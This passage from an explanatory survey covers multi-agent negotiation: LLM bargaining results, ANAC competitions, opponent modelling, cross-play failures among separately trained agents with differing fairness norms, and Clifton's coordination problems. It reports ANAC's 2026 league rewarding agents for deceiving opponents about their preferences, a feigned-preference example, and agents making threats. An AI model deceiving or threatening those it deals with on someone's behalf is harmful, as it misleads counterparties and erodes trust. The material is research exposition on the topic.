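| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

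This problem is easier than the one in the theorem, because only one side has a secret and it can take only two values. Rational agents would eventually realise all of the profit, so the models themselves caused nearly all of their losses. Excluding the cost of delay, 63% of the shortfall came from poor contract terms, 24% from failed negotiations and 12% from contracts that lost money for one side.

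The delay comes fairly clearly from the supplier's opening offer. In equilibrium, a supplier who moves first makes an offer that only a retailer with high demand will accept, and a retailer with low demand makes a counteroffer in the second round. The models playing the supplier instead opened with about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither. How much the delay matters depends on how much value a deal loses each round. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, since two language models can exchange offers in seconds.

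The weakest group accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Within the weakest group, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, which are not reasoning models, and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a reasoning model. Most of the errors occurred because retailers overestimated their revenue, and a few lines of ordinary code could have caught them.

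The models also divided the profit more evenly than the theory predicts. When delay cost the retailer much more than the supplier, the retailer got 40% of the profit, while the equilibrium share was about 13%. When delay cost the supplier much more, the retailer got 71%, while the equilibrium share was about 91%.

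## Negotiation competitions between programs that are strangers

When two agents negotiate only over price, each can gain only what the other gives up. If they also have to settle a delivery date and payment terms, both can gain if each concedes on the issues that matter less to it, but first they have to find out which issues matter less to the other side.

Researchers have tested programs on this problem since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual tournament in which teams submit agents that negotiate with each other. The first edition had 7 participants, and more than 850 had taken part by 2025, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026).

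An ANAC domain is a list of issues with several options for each, and a deal consists of one option for each issue. Suppose North is selling straw to South at a fixed price. They still have to agree on delivery (week 1, 2 or 3 of August) and payment (on delivery, after 30 days or after 60 days). Both agents know the nine possible deals, but each knows only its own utilities.

ANAC agents usually have additive utility functions. Such an agent scores each option from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by the issue's weight, and adds the results. North gives payment a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3, and wants to deliver late and get its money early. South gives delivery a weight of 0.8 and payment 0.2, and wants early delivery and late payment. Each cell below gives North's utility and then South's.

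| | Payment on delivery | Payment after 30 days | Payment after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0, 1 |
| Week 2 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.60 |
| Week 3 | 1, 0 | 0.65, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.20 |

Meeting halfway on both issues gives each farm 0.50. Delivery in week 1 with payment on delivery gives them 0.70 and 0.80, because each gets its way on the issue it cares about more.

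In the alternating-offers protocol, the agents take turns proposing complete deals until one accepts, one walks away or time runs out. The protocol doesn't require agents to concede. They can't use the Zeuthen strategy, because it requires knowing the other side's utilities.

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 competition in detail. Each negotiation was limited to three minutes. Without a deadline, an agent could have learned its opponent's preferences by trying a huge number of offers. In some domains, deals also lost value over time. In the one with the steepest discount, a deal worth 0.90 at the start was worth 0.59 halfway through. The agents got no information about how likely any set of preferences was, so they had no common prior.

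### Bidding and accepting

A typical agent has three parts: a bidding strategy that chooses offers, an opponent model that estimates the other side's preferences, and an acceptance strategy that determines when to accept an offer.

Many bidding strategies set a target utility that falls as the deadline approaches. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed a formula for this in the 1990s. If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, the target in its simplest form is

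**minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − t^(1/e))**

The number e controls the shape of the curve. An agent with a small e, which researchers call a Boulware agent, holds out and then gives way quickly near the end. One with a large e, a Conceder, gives way early. Suppose both start by demanding 1 and are willing to go down to 0.20:

| Time in a three-minute negotiation | Stubborn agent (e = 0.2) | Yielding agent (e = 2) |
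|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| 90 seconds | 0.975 | 0.43 |
| 162 seconds | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The stubborn agent makes about 40% of its concessions in the last 18 seconds, so it may run out of time to make them if its opponent is slow to reply.

A simple acceptance strategy is to accept any offer that meets the current target. BRAMAgent, a finalist in 2011, accepted offers worth more than 93% of its maximum utility in the first minute, then lowered the threshold to 85%, 70% and finally 20% for the last five seconds. AgentK2 instead estimated the chance that its opponent would make a better offer later.

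### Guessing what the other side wants

Several deals may meet an agent's target but differ greatly in value to its opponent. An opponent model helps the agent choose between them.

The simplest models count how often the other side offers each option. Suppose South makes five offers, all for delivery in week 1, and asks for 60 days to pay in three of them and 30 days in the other two. North gives the most common option on each issue a score of 1 and scores the others in proportion, so 30 days gets 2/3 and payment on delivery, which South never offered, gets 0. North also assumes that South cares more about an issue if it sticks to one option. Week 1 appeared five times and 60 days three times, so North estimates the weights at 5/8 for delivery and 3/8 for payment.

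If North's target has now fallen to 0.65, it can choose from four deals:

| Deal | Utility to North | Estimated utility to South | True utility to South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3, payment on delivery | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Week 2, payment on delivery | 0.85 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Week 1, payment on delivery | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Week 3, payment after 30 days | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

North offers week 1 with payment on delivery, and South will accept once its target drops to 0.80. The estimates are rough but good enough to find the trade that helps both farms.

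A Bayesian model starts with a list of possible opponents and a probability for each. Suppose North considers two types of South equally likely. Both want early delivery and late payment, but one gives delivery a weight of 0.8 and the other gives that weight to payment. North assumes that South offers each of its two favourite deals 43% of the time and each of the other seven 2% of the time.

After each offer, North multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have made the offer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The three offers with 60 days to pay don't change the probabilities, because both types rate that deal highest. But the first type is 21.5 times as likely as the second to offer week 1 with 30 days to pay. After one such offer, North's estimate of the probability that South cares more about delivery is 96%, and after two it is 99.8%. North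 now correctly estimates that week 1 with payment on delivery is worth 0.80 to South.

The Bayesian estimate is more accurate here because the real South was on North's list. An ANAC agent's designer has to invent the list, and if no candidate on it resembles the actual opponent, the model can still assign a high probability to a wrong candidate.

A model can also predict an opponent's behaviour without estimating its goals. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) studies two players who repeatedly demand shares of a sum of money and get nothing in any round where their demands exceed the total. Each player counts the other's responses to its moves. If a player starts with a count of 1 for each of two possible responses and then sees the first response in three of four rounds, it estimates the chance of that response next time at 4 in 6.

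Counting and Bayesian models of preferences both rely on agents mostly offering deals they like. South could instead insist on 60 days to pay and alternate between weeks 1 and 2. This bluff probably wouldn't harm South in the early rounds, because North will refuse week 2 with 60 days to pay, which is worth only 0.15 to it. North's Bayesian model would then assign a 99.8% probability to South caring mainly about payment.

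The bluff would backfire here. If North looked for the deal with the largest Nash product, counting no deal as 0 for both, it would propose week 3 with payment after 30 days. That deal is worth 0.65 to North and 0.10 to South, less for each than the deal North would have found without the bluff. To gain from bluffing, South needs to know something about North's preferences, just as Ada needed to know about Ben's letters. North could add a bluffing South to its list of types, but a South for which payment really mattered might make exactly the same offers.

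### The 2011 competition

Eighteen teams entered the 2011 competition, each with an agent and a domain of its own. The best eight agents reached the final, which used eight domains submitted by their teams. Each agent played both sides of every domain. The organisers started a fresh copy of each agent for every negotiation, so it could learn about its opponent only during the three minutes that the negotiation lasted. They later ran the final 30 times to get more reliable results.

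| Domain | Possible deals | Average distance from the Pareto frontier | Best average score | Worst average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or Die | 3 | 0 | 0.571 (HardHeaded and BRAMAgent) | 0.137 |
| Laptop | 27 | 0.295 | 0.750 (IAMhaggler2011) | 0.631 |
| Company Acquisition | 384 | 0.121 | 0.813 (IAMhaggler2011) | 0.747 |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.492 | 0.765 (ValueModelAgent) | 0.668 |
| Amsterdam Trip | 3,024 | 0.254 | 0.929 (Gahboninho) | 0.739 |
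| Camera | 3,600 | 0.450 | 0.811 (HardHeaded) | 0.665 |
| Car | 15,625 | 0.136 | 0.958 (HardHeaded) | 0.786 |
| Energy | 390,625 | 0.149 | 0.682 (Gahboninho) | 0.037 |

The Pareto frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal deals. The distances in the table are averages over all possible deals, so they measure how easy it is to pick a wasteful deal, not how wasteful the agents' agreements were. In Grocery, where two people with different tastes shop together, a randomly chosen basket is usually poor for the pair.

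HardHeaded, from the Delft University of Technology, won with an average utility of 0.749. Gahboninho came second with 0.740 and IAMhaggler2011 third with 0.686. The next four scored about 0.68, with no statistically significant differences between them, and ValueModelAgent came last with 0.617. Several of the analysts had entered their own agents, the best of which came third.

HardHeaded lowered its target on a fixed schedule, slowly at first and then faster. It counted the options in its opponent's offers and used the counts to choose among deals that were about equally good for itself. If the domain had a discount, it switched to a more yielding strategy after a while. It got the best score in only three of the eight domains, one of them a tie, but did well in the two with the strongest conflicts of interest, Energy and Nice or Die.

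The Nice or Die domain has only three possible deals. The fair deal gives each agent 0.30, while each of the two selfish deals gives one agent 1 and the other 0.16. All three are Pareto-optimal, although a coin toss between the selfish deals would give each agent 0.58 on average. ValueModelAgent had a fixed rule never to accept less than 0.70, so it could accept only its own selfish deal here. The same rule may well explain its very low score in Energy.

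Baarslag and colleagues also paired the finalists with two simple opponents, one that never moved from its favourite deal and one that steadily lowered its target. They measured each finalist's concessions on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (offering the opponent's favourite deal).

| Agent | Concession to the steady conceder | Concession to the opponent that never moved |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.04 | 0.62 |
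| TheNegotiator | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Gahboninho | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

HardHeaded conceded almost nothing to an opponent that was already conceding, and it gave in less than the other three did to an opponent that wouldn't concede.

An agent's success depends heavily on its opponents. Gahboninho had won the qualifying round with a score of 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708. It tested whether its opponent was willing to concede and, if so, conceded almost nothing. The qualifying round had more weak opponents to exploit, although the teams could also revise their agents before the final. Baarslag and colleagues found that some strategies did well in the tournament only by exploiting weaker agents, and did not do well against top agents or copies of themselves. An agent can therefore win such a tournament without being one that people would want everyone to use. By 2022 the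 main league also measured the sum of both agents' utilities, according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), an account of one of that year's entries.

### Several deals in a row, and a prize for deception

In the main league of 2025, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its utility depended on the whole set of deals. A job hunter bargained with employers over salary and office days, then kept only the best offer. A buyer tried to get a target total, such as ten units, from several sellers. Each agent had to decide how much to concede without knowing what it could get later. A buyer with 11 options for each of ten sellers has about 26 billion possible combinations.

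RUFL, from Rutgers University, and SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, tied for first place. RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth and estimated how likely each was. SAC Agent lowered its target over time, much as Faratin, Sierra and Jennings had proposed, but used reinforcement learning to decide how fast. Most earlier ANAC agents had instead followed hand-written rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024).

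Aydoğan and colleagues write that agents limit their performance if they ignore future deals, but they list both SAC Agent and the third-placed UfunATAgent among the agents that ignored them. The rankings weren't very stable either, as UfunATAgent had come 11th of the 12 finalists in the qualifying round, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025).

ANAC also has a league in which agents run factories in a simulated supply chain and bargain with many suppliers and customers at once. In 2025, for the second year in a row, the winners relied more on rules of thumb about the business than on elaborate models of their opponents. One of them, AS0, worked out its expected manufacturing and storage costs and refused to sell for less. CautiousOneShotAgent, which had won the simpler of the league's two tracks in 2024, still had the top score in that track in 2025.

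In 2026 the main league directly rewarded agents for deceiving each other about their preferences. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), two agents bargained over several issues without knowing each other's utilities or reservation values. Each agent's score for the deal was its gain over its reservation value, divided by the largest gain it could make. The two agents also split an extra point according to how accurately each had estimated the other's utility function.

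Leaving ties aside, accuracy is the share of pairs of deals that an agent's estimate puts in the right order. If A orders 90% of the pairs correctly for B, and B orders 60% correctly for A, then A gets 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 of the extra point and B gets 0.4. An agent could therefore score by understanding its opponent or by confusing it. The extra point was worth as much as the best possible deal, so an agent might have gained by accepting a slightly worse deal to hide its preferences.

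The league's rules illustrate how deception can also get a negotiator a better deal. Anna and Bart are dividing apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are open about this, Anna might get the cherries, Bart the bananas, and each half of the apples. But if Anna knows that Bart wants the bananas, she can pretend that she wants them most too. She then concedes them in return for the cherries and all the apples, and Bart thinks he has done well.

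ChangAgent led the public leaderboard, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 and Snake, when the organisers froze it before the final, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). This ranking was preliminary, and the organisers announced the official winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026.

### Too many deals, and issues that depend on each other

A negotiation over two issues with three options each has nine possible deals, which an agent can easily list. The 2014 competition had domains with 10 to 50 issues and ten options for each, according to *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019). Even the smallest had ten billion possible deals, so an agent that checked a million per second would need almost three hours to check them all.

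Agents therefore have to sample. The agent in that paper uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. In 2011, Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011 simply proposed random deals that met their targets. This was quick, so they could make a great many offers and use their opponents' replies as a guide.

The 2014 domains also had non-additive utilities, meaning that the value of one option could depend on another, so an agent couldn't score the issues separately and add up the results. Counting how often an opponent asks for each option can mislead an agent in such domains, because the opponent may want that option only in certain combinations.

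Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, tackle both problems by changing the protocol. Suppose two colleagues have to choose a standard computer for their office, with an Intel or AMD processor and either Windows or Linux. They rank the four combinations as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
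|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Intel, Windows | AMD, Linux | Intel, Linux | AMD, Windows |
| Column | Intel, Linux | AMD, Linux | AMD, Windows | Intel, Windows |

If they settled the processor first, both would choose Intel. They would then have to pick an operating system, and one of them would get its third or last choice.

Under the protocol, each colleague privately names the branch that could still lead to the best result for them, and may not name the same branch twice. A branch opens once both have named it, even in different rounds.

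1. Both name Intel, so the two Intel computers become available.
2. Row names Intel with Windows and Column names Intel with Linux.
3. The best result either can still hope for is now AMD with Linux, so both name AMD.
4. Both name AMD with Linux, and they have an agreement.

Each side gets its second choice without revealing its full ranking to the other. In larger problems, this procedure may produce several agreements that are close to optimal, and a second phase searches for improvements that help both sides. The agents need to examine only a small part of the possible deals, but the outcome depends on each side always following its true ranking.

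### What an agent doesn't know about its own side

So far each agent has known its own utilities exactly. In practice, North's owner may not have told her agent how she would weigh late payment against early delivery.

The protocol of Li and colleagues needs only rankings, and lets an agent treat some deals as incomparable. An agent may then accept one deal in place of another unless it strictly prefers the other. This keeps the negotiation moving, but if two deals are incomparable only because nobody asked the owner about them, the agent may give away something she cares about. The agent can ask her, but she won't want to answer hundreds of questions, so it makes sense to ask only those that could change the next offer. Once South is clearly holding out for week 1, for instance, it hardly matters how much North's owner prefers week 3 to week 2.

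The other side's reservation value is harder to learn, since an agent benefits from hiding it. The 2011 finalists instead tried to predict how far an opponent would concede. AgentK2 used the average and spread of past offers to estimate the best offer it could still expect, and lowered its target towards that estimate. IAMhaggler2011 chose its concessions using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives a forecast together with its uncertainty.

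These forecasts work much better against opponents that concede early. Suppose South's target starts at 1 and its minimum is either 0.20 or 0.60. If South follows the yielding curve from earlier, its target halfway through the negotiation will be 0.43 or 0.72, which North could probably tell apart. On the stubborn curve, it will be 0.975 or 0.988. A stubborn agent's offers therefore reveal little about its minimum until near the end, when its opponent has little time left to use the information.

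### People as opponents

People get frustrated, make mistakes and sometimes reject offers that would benefit them. In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Kraus (2016) reviews several agents that her group built to negotiate with people.

One early agent played an equilibrium strategy in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. It never changed its proposals, because its strategy didn't require it to, and the people negotiating with it became so annoyed that they often reached no agreement. The researchers then added rules of thumb, such as opening with room to bargain and accepting slightly less than the equilibrium payoff. The new version, EQH, scored higher than people did in both roles, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

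The researchers designed QOAgent for negotiations in which neither side knows the other's preferences. It had a short list of possible opponent types and updated their probabilities after every move, as North did with South. Instead of maximizing its own expected utility, it looked for offers that were good for itself but also reasonable for the other side. In one experiment the two sides played England and Zimbabwe negotiating over tobacco control, and in another they played an employer and a job candidate negotiating after an interview. QOAgent did significantly better than people when it played England or the candidate, but not in the other two roles.

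Its successor, KBAgent, added a database of past negotiations between other people and used it to estimate which offers people tend to accept and which they are likely to make. KBAgent did significantly better than people in both roles. It negotiated with each person only once, so it benefited from knowledge of people in general, and a fairly small number of past negotiations was enough to provide that knowledge.

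Similar methods worked in games where the players could reveal their private information before bargaining. The agent SIGAL learned from data how people respond to offers and disclosures. It did better than people, who did better than agents that played an equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium agents made very selfish offers in the last round, and people rejected most of them. SIGAL revealed its information gradually and made offers that people liked without giving up much.

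KBAgent did poorly when the researchers simply connected it to a chat window. It proposed complete deals, while people in a chat tend to settle one issue at a time. A version called NegoChat, which could make partial agreements, got better deals for itself in less time. However, people did worse on average against NegoChat than against KBAgent, so part of NegoChat's improvement came from leaving them with less.

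ANAC ran a trial league of 1,456 negotiations between agents and people in 2025, and held the first full edition in 2026. Agents exchanged offers and free text with people. The league had separate winners for the agent's own gain and for how people rated the experience (ANAC, *Human-Agent Negotiation*, 2026). In a league planned for 2027, an agent and a person will negotiate as a team against a third party (ANAC, 2026).

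## Independently trained agents that disagree about fairness

In the negotiation competitions, each agent had to guess the other side's preferences. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained in 2021 knew each other's preferences exactly, but they often failed to cooperate because they had separately learned different ideas of a fair outcome. They were small programs playing simple games, very different from the language models that companies now deploy.

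### Two concerts and three rules

Row and Column want to go to a concert together. Row prefers Bach, Column prefers Stravinsky, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. This is the Battle of the Sexes again, now often called Bach or Stravinsky.

A welfare function ranks outcomes for the group. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the two agents' payoffs, egalitarian welfare is the lower payoff, and Nash welfare is the Nash product, which here is the product of the payoffs because the disagreement point is 0 for both agents. The table shows all three for a symmetric and an asymmetric version of the game.

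| Version | Outcome | Row, Column | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both Bach | 3, 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Symmetric | Both Stravinsky | 2, 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Symmetric | Fair coin | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Asymmetric | Both Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Asymmetric | Both Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric | Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

In the symmetric version, a coin toss that both agents can see resolves the disagreement. It is best for the worse-off agent and maximizes the product of the agents' expected payoffs, and no other option gives a larger sum. Agents that meet repeatedly could take turns instead.

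In the asymmetric version, Bach maximizes utilitarian welfare, Stravinsky maximizes egalitarian welfare, and the coin toss maximizes Nash welfare. The coin toss is now one of three disputed answers. Row can object that it lowers the total payoff, and Column can object that it leaves one of them with less than 2.

Some demands are still plainly unreasonable. Suppose Row and Column would get 15 and 10 from Bach, and 1 and 11 from Stravinsky. An impartial rule has to rank payoffs of 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both agents would prefer 15 and 10 to 11 and 1. So no impartial rule supports Column's insistence on Stravinsky.

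Each of the three rules has a weakness. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten, which only changes their units, makes the utilitarian rule switch to Stravinsky and the egalitarian rule switch to Bach. The Nash rule doesn't depend on the units, but it can leave Column worse off when Row's options improve. If Row's payoff from Bach rises from 4 to 6, the Nash rule chooses Bach 75% of the time, and Column's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

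A fourth rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky, gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible payoff. In the asymmetric game this fraction is three quarters, so the rule agrees with the Nash function. Stastny and colleagues list this rule as one under which better opportunities never make anyone worse off, but in the example with 6 it would lower Column's payoff to about 1.43. Two principals could know all these arguments and still reasonably choose different rules.

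### Learning to cooperate

The experiments used two social dilemmas and two bargaining problems. The social dilemmas were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Both do best in the long run if each collects only its own colour.

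The first bargaining problem was the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, also played repeatedly. The second was a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. Both agents must step on a "Cooperation coin" together to collect it, while a "Disagreement coin" can be collected only by the agent of the matching colour. The agents' total reward is largest if they always go for the Cooperation coin, but one agent then gets more than the other. An agent that cares about equality would sometimes let the one with less reward take a Disagreement coin.

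Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One of them, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, by Lerer and Peysakhovich, first learns a plan for both agents to cooperate and a way to punish. During play, it compares the other agent's moves with the cooperative plan and punishes for a while if it detects defection. In the original version, the cooperative plan maximized total reward. Stastny and colleagues changed the algorithm so that the plan could maximize any welfare function and the punishment minimized the other agent's reward.

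They used the utilitarian function and an "inequity-averse" one, which is the total reward minus a penalty for any gap between the agents' recent rewards. With a large enough penalty, Stravinsky scores highest under the second function.

The other algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to earn more against the other agent's current behaviour. A LOLA learner also estimates how its adjustment will change what the other agent learns next, and how that will affect its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this can lead two selfish learners to cooperate, since each learns to make defection unprofitable for the other.

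### Partners from different training runs

Researchers usually test negotiating agents in self-play, where partners come from the same training run, rather than in cross-play, where they come from different runs. When two companies deploy agents without coordinating, those agents are in effect negotiating in cross-play.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky. Across 40 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 2.69 for Row and 1.34 for Column in self-play. In cross-play they averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much.

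Most runs ended at one of three arrangements: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or taking turns, even though nobody had given these agents different goals or principles. These arrangements are also the ones that maximize the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions. When agents from runs that had ended differently were paired, they failed to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had only one cooperative arrangement, all the LOLA pairs cooperated in cross-play.

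The tit-for-tat agents show the effect of the welfare function more directly:

| Pair in Bach or Stravinsky | Payoff to Row | Payoff to Column |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

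With one agent of each kind, one always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky, and both got nothing for the whole game.

To compare all four games, the published paper scores each pair on how close it came to the best possible value of a welfare function w:

**(w of the result − w of complete failure) ÷ (largest possible w − w of complete failure)**

The measure calculates this for every welfare function in the experiment and keeps the highest score. Always choosing Stravinsky scores only 4/5 on the sum of payoffs but 1 on equality, so its final score is 1. Using the highest score avoids favoring one welfare function over another, and a low score means that the agents did badly by all of them.

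In the two dilemmas, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the partners followed the same welfare function and steeply when they followed different ones. LOLA in the bargaining Coin Game was an exception, because nearly all of its agents had learned fairly equal arrangements and so had little to disagree about.

The researchers discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins, and chose the training settings that worked best in self-play. Poor training alone therefore does not explain the failures in cross-play.

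### Asking before punishing

When tit-for-tat agents follow different norms, they can mistake a disagreement for cheating. In the bargaining Coin Game, an inequity-averse agent may take a Disagreement coin to even out the rewards, and a utilitarian partner punishes this as a departure from its own plan. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents don't interpret the mismatch as defection, but they also can't respond to it.

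Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can switch between norms. Such a norm-adaptive agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and works as follows:

1. It picks a function from the list, at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the other agent departs from this plan, it checks whether the other is merely following a different welfare function.
3. If so, it picks again from its list.
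4. If the other agent is defecting, it punishes, as ordinary tit-for-tat does.

Suppose both agents accept either concert, and each picks one at random, then picks again after every mismatch. They have a 50% chance of matching each round, so on average they miss one concert before they settle on the same one. If only Row is flexible, it keeps picking until it matches Column's choice.

In the Bach or Stravinsky experiments, the agents failed only when their lists had nothing in common. Stastny and colleagues point out that this resembles the overlapping offers of 1985. The difference is that the agents now offer principles instead of particular deals.

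The improvement in the bargaining Coin Game was also large. These are the cross-play scores:

| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms did serious harm in only one of the two ways of assigning them to the agents, probably because one agent gains more from Cooperation coins. If that agent is utilitarian, it punishes its poorer partner for taking extra coins. If the richer agent cares about equality and the poorer one doesn't, the richer agent would let its partner take extra coins, but the partner never does.

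### The price of flexibility

Flexible agents avoid breakdowns, but others can take advantage of them. In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues let the agents announce which welfare functions they accept before playing. If the lists overlap, chance picks one of the shared functions. Otherwise each agent falls back on its own favourite. The payoffs to Row and Column are:

| Row accepts | Column: utilitarian only | Column: inequity-averse only | Column: both |
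|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1.5. Row could get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian function, and Column could get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one, but if both insist, both get nothing. Flexibility gives either agent a higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other will insist is above 1 in 3.

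The published paper claims that replacing a one-rule agent with a flexible one leaves neither side worse off. This is true if the other agent has a single rule, but if the other agent is flexible, Row's payoff falls from 4 to 3.

A short proof shows that better programming cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose Row insists on Bach and Column insists on Stravinsky, and each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium in which the other goes along with it. Column can't get more than 1 by insisting, because otherwise it would have no reason to go along with Bach, and the Bach arrangement would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Row can't get more than 2.

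Two agents that nobody can exploit, but that follow different norms, can get at most 2 and 1 on average, because an agent that lets an insistent opponent get more than this gives it a reason to insist. They could get exactly 2 and 1 by both going to Bach a third of the time, both going to Stravinsky a third of the time, and going to different concerts the rest of the time.

Without such an arrangement, the agents can do much worse. An agent might punish the first departure from its norm by holding down the other's payoff forever. If both do this, Row always chooses Bach and Column always chooses Stravinsky, so both get 0 from then on.

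All of this assumes that the agents know each other's rewards. Stastny and colleagues say this may be unrealistic, because principals have reasons to misrepresent their preferences. If Row doesn't know Column's rewards, it can't tell a principled demand from a greedy one, because Column insists on Stravinsky in the same way whether the payoffs are 2 and 2 or 1 and 11. A norm-adaptive agent would need to estimate those payoffs before deciding whether to give way or punish.

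### When the partners want the same thing

An agent loses nothing by being flexible if the agents don't care which arrangement they reach. The working draft applies the same announcement procedure to a pure coordination game, in which both agents get 1 if they choose the same option. An agent that accepts both options gets 1 whatever its partner announces, so it has no reason to insist on one.

Agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate if they can't tell each other what they will choose. Suppose two agents must each choose one of ten doors. They get 1 each if they both choose the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 each if they both choose the tenth. One pair that trains together may settle on door 4, and another pair on door 7. If each training run settles on one of the first nine doors at random, agents from different runs match only 1 time in 9.

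In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a training method for such cases. It shuffles interchangeable parts of the game between the partners during training, so an agent can't rely on an arbitrary label. The first nine doors are interchangeable but the tenth is not, so agents learn to choose the tenth and get 0.9 every time.

Research on ad hoc teamwork addresses a similar problem. An agent has to join teammates it has never worked with and whose programs it can't change, so it tries to work out how they behave and adapts to them.

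Neither approach solves the asymmetric concert game. Shuffling labels doesn't help because Bach and Stravinsky are not interchangeable there. An agent that adapts to its partner will reach an agreement, but a stubborn partner will determine which one.

### Could the principals simply agree beforehand?

Clifton treats deploying AI agents as a game in which each principal chooses an agent. He argues that the principals face two coordination problems.

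The first is equilibrium selection. Agents trained separately may maximize the same welfare function in different ways. Suppose both companies choose the Nash function and train their agents to take turns. If one agent starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, and neither adjusts, they will always go to different concerts.

The second is prior selection, which arises when agents have private information. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving in would lower the target's payoff by 3 and the threatened action would lower it by 10. The target should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the threat is real. It puts the chance at 20%, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 50%. The threatener therefore commits to the threat, expecting the target to give in. The target refuses and the threatener carries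 out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

If both had used 20% and known it, the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no commitment. If both had used 50%, the target would have given in, which is bad for the target but avoids the destruction.

An obvious objection is that the principals can talk to each other before deploying their agents. If they can agree on the agents' norms, priors and strategies, they might as well build one agent to act for both of them. On this view, the remaining difficulty is the more general problem of knowing too little about one's partner.

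One reply is that principals may be able to agree on a few things even if they cannot settle every situation their agents will meet. They could agree on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters, for example, or on a standard for judging which beliefs best fit the evidence both sides have seen. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work, because the target of a threat would claim not to believe the threat. Having several agents is also useful because a single one concentrates power and leaves no backup if it fails.

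The objection seems strong for two farms that share a harvester, because their owners could agree on a welfare function over the phone. It is weaker for companies whose agents will deal with thousands of other agents. But even a crude agreement, such as always adding the Nash function to the list, would guarantee that the lists of norm-adaptive agents overlap.

### People and language models in the same kind of game

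People also have trouble with asymmetric games. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, had 144 students play repeated versions of the concert game. In one version, Row gets 20 and Column 0 if Row has its way, Column gets 10 and Row 0 if Column does, and both lose 1 if they clash. Three principles give different answers:

| Principle | What they do | Average to Row | Average to Column |
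|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Row always gets its way | 20 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | They take turns | 10 | 5 |
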